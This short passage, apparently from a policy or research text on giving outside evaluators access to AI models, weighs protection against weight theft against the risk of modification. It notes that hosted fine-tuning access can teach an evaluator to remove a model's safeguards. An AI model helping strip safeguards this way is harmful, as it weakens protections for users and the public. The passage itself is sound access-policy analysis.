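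Those measures protect better against theft than against modification. An evaluator using a hosted fine-tuning service can learn how to remove the model's safeguards even if every weight stays on the developer's machines. An interface that returns limited readings from the model's internals may be safer for a developer worried about this, even though it ranks as deeper access than fine-tuning on Charnock and colleagues' scale.
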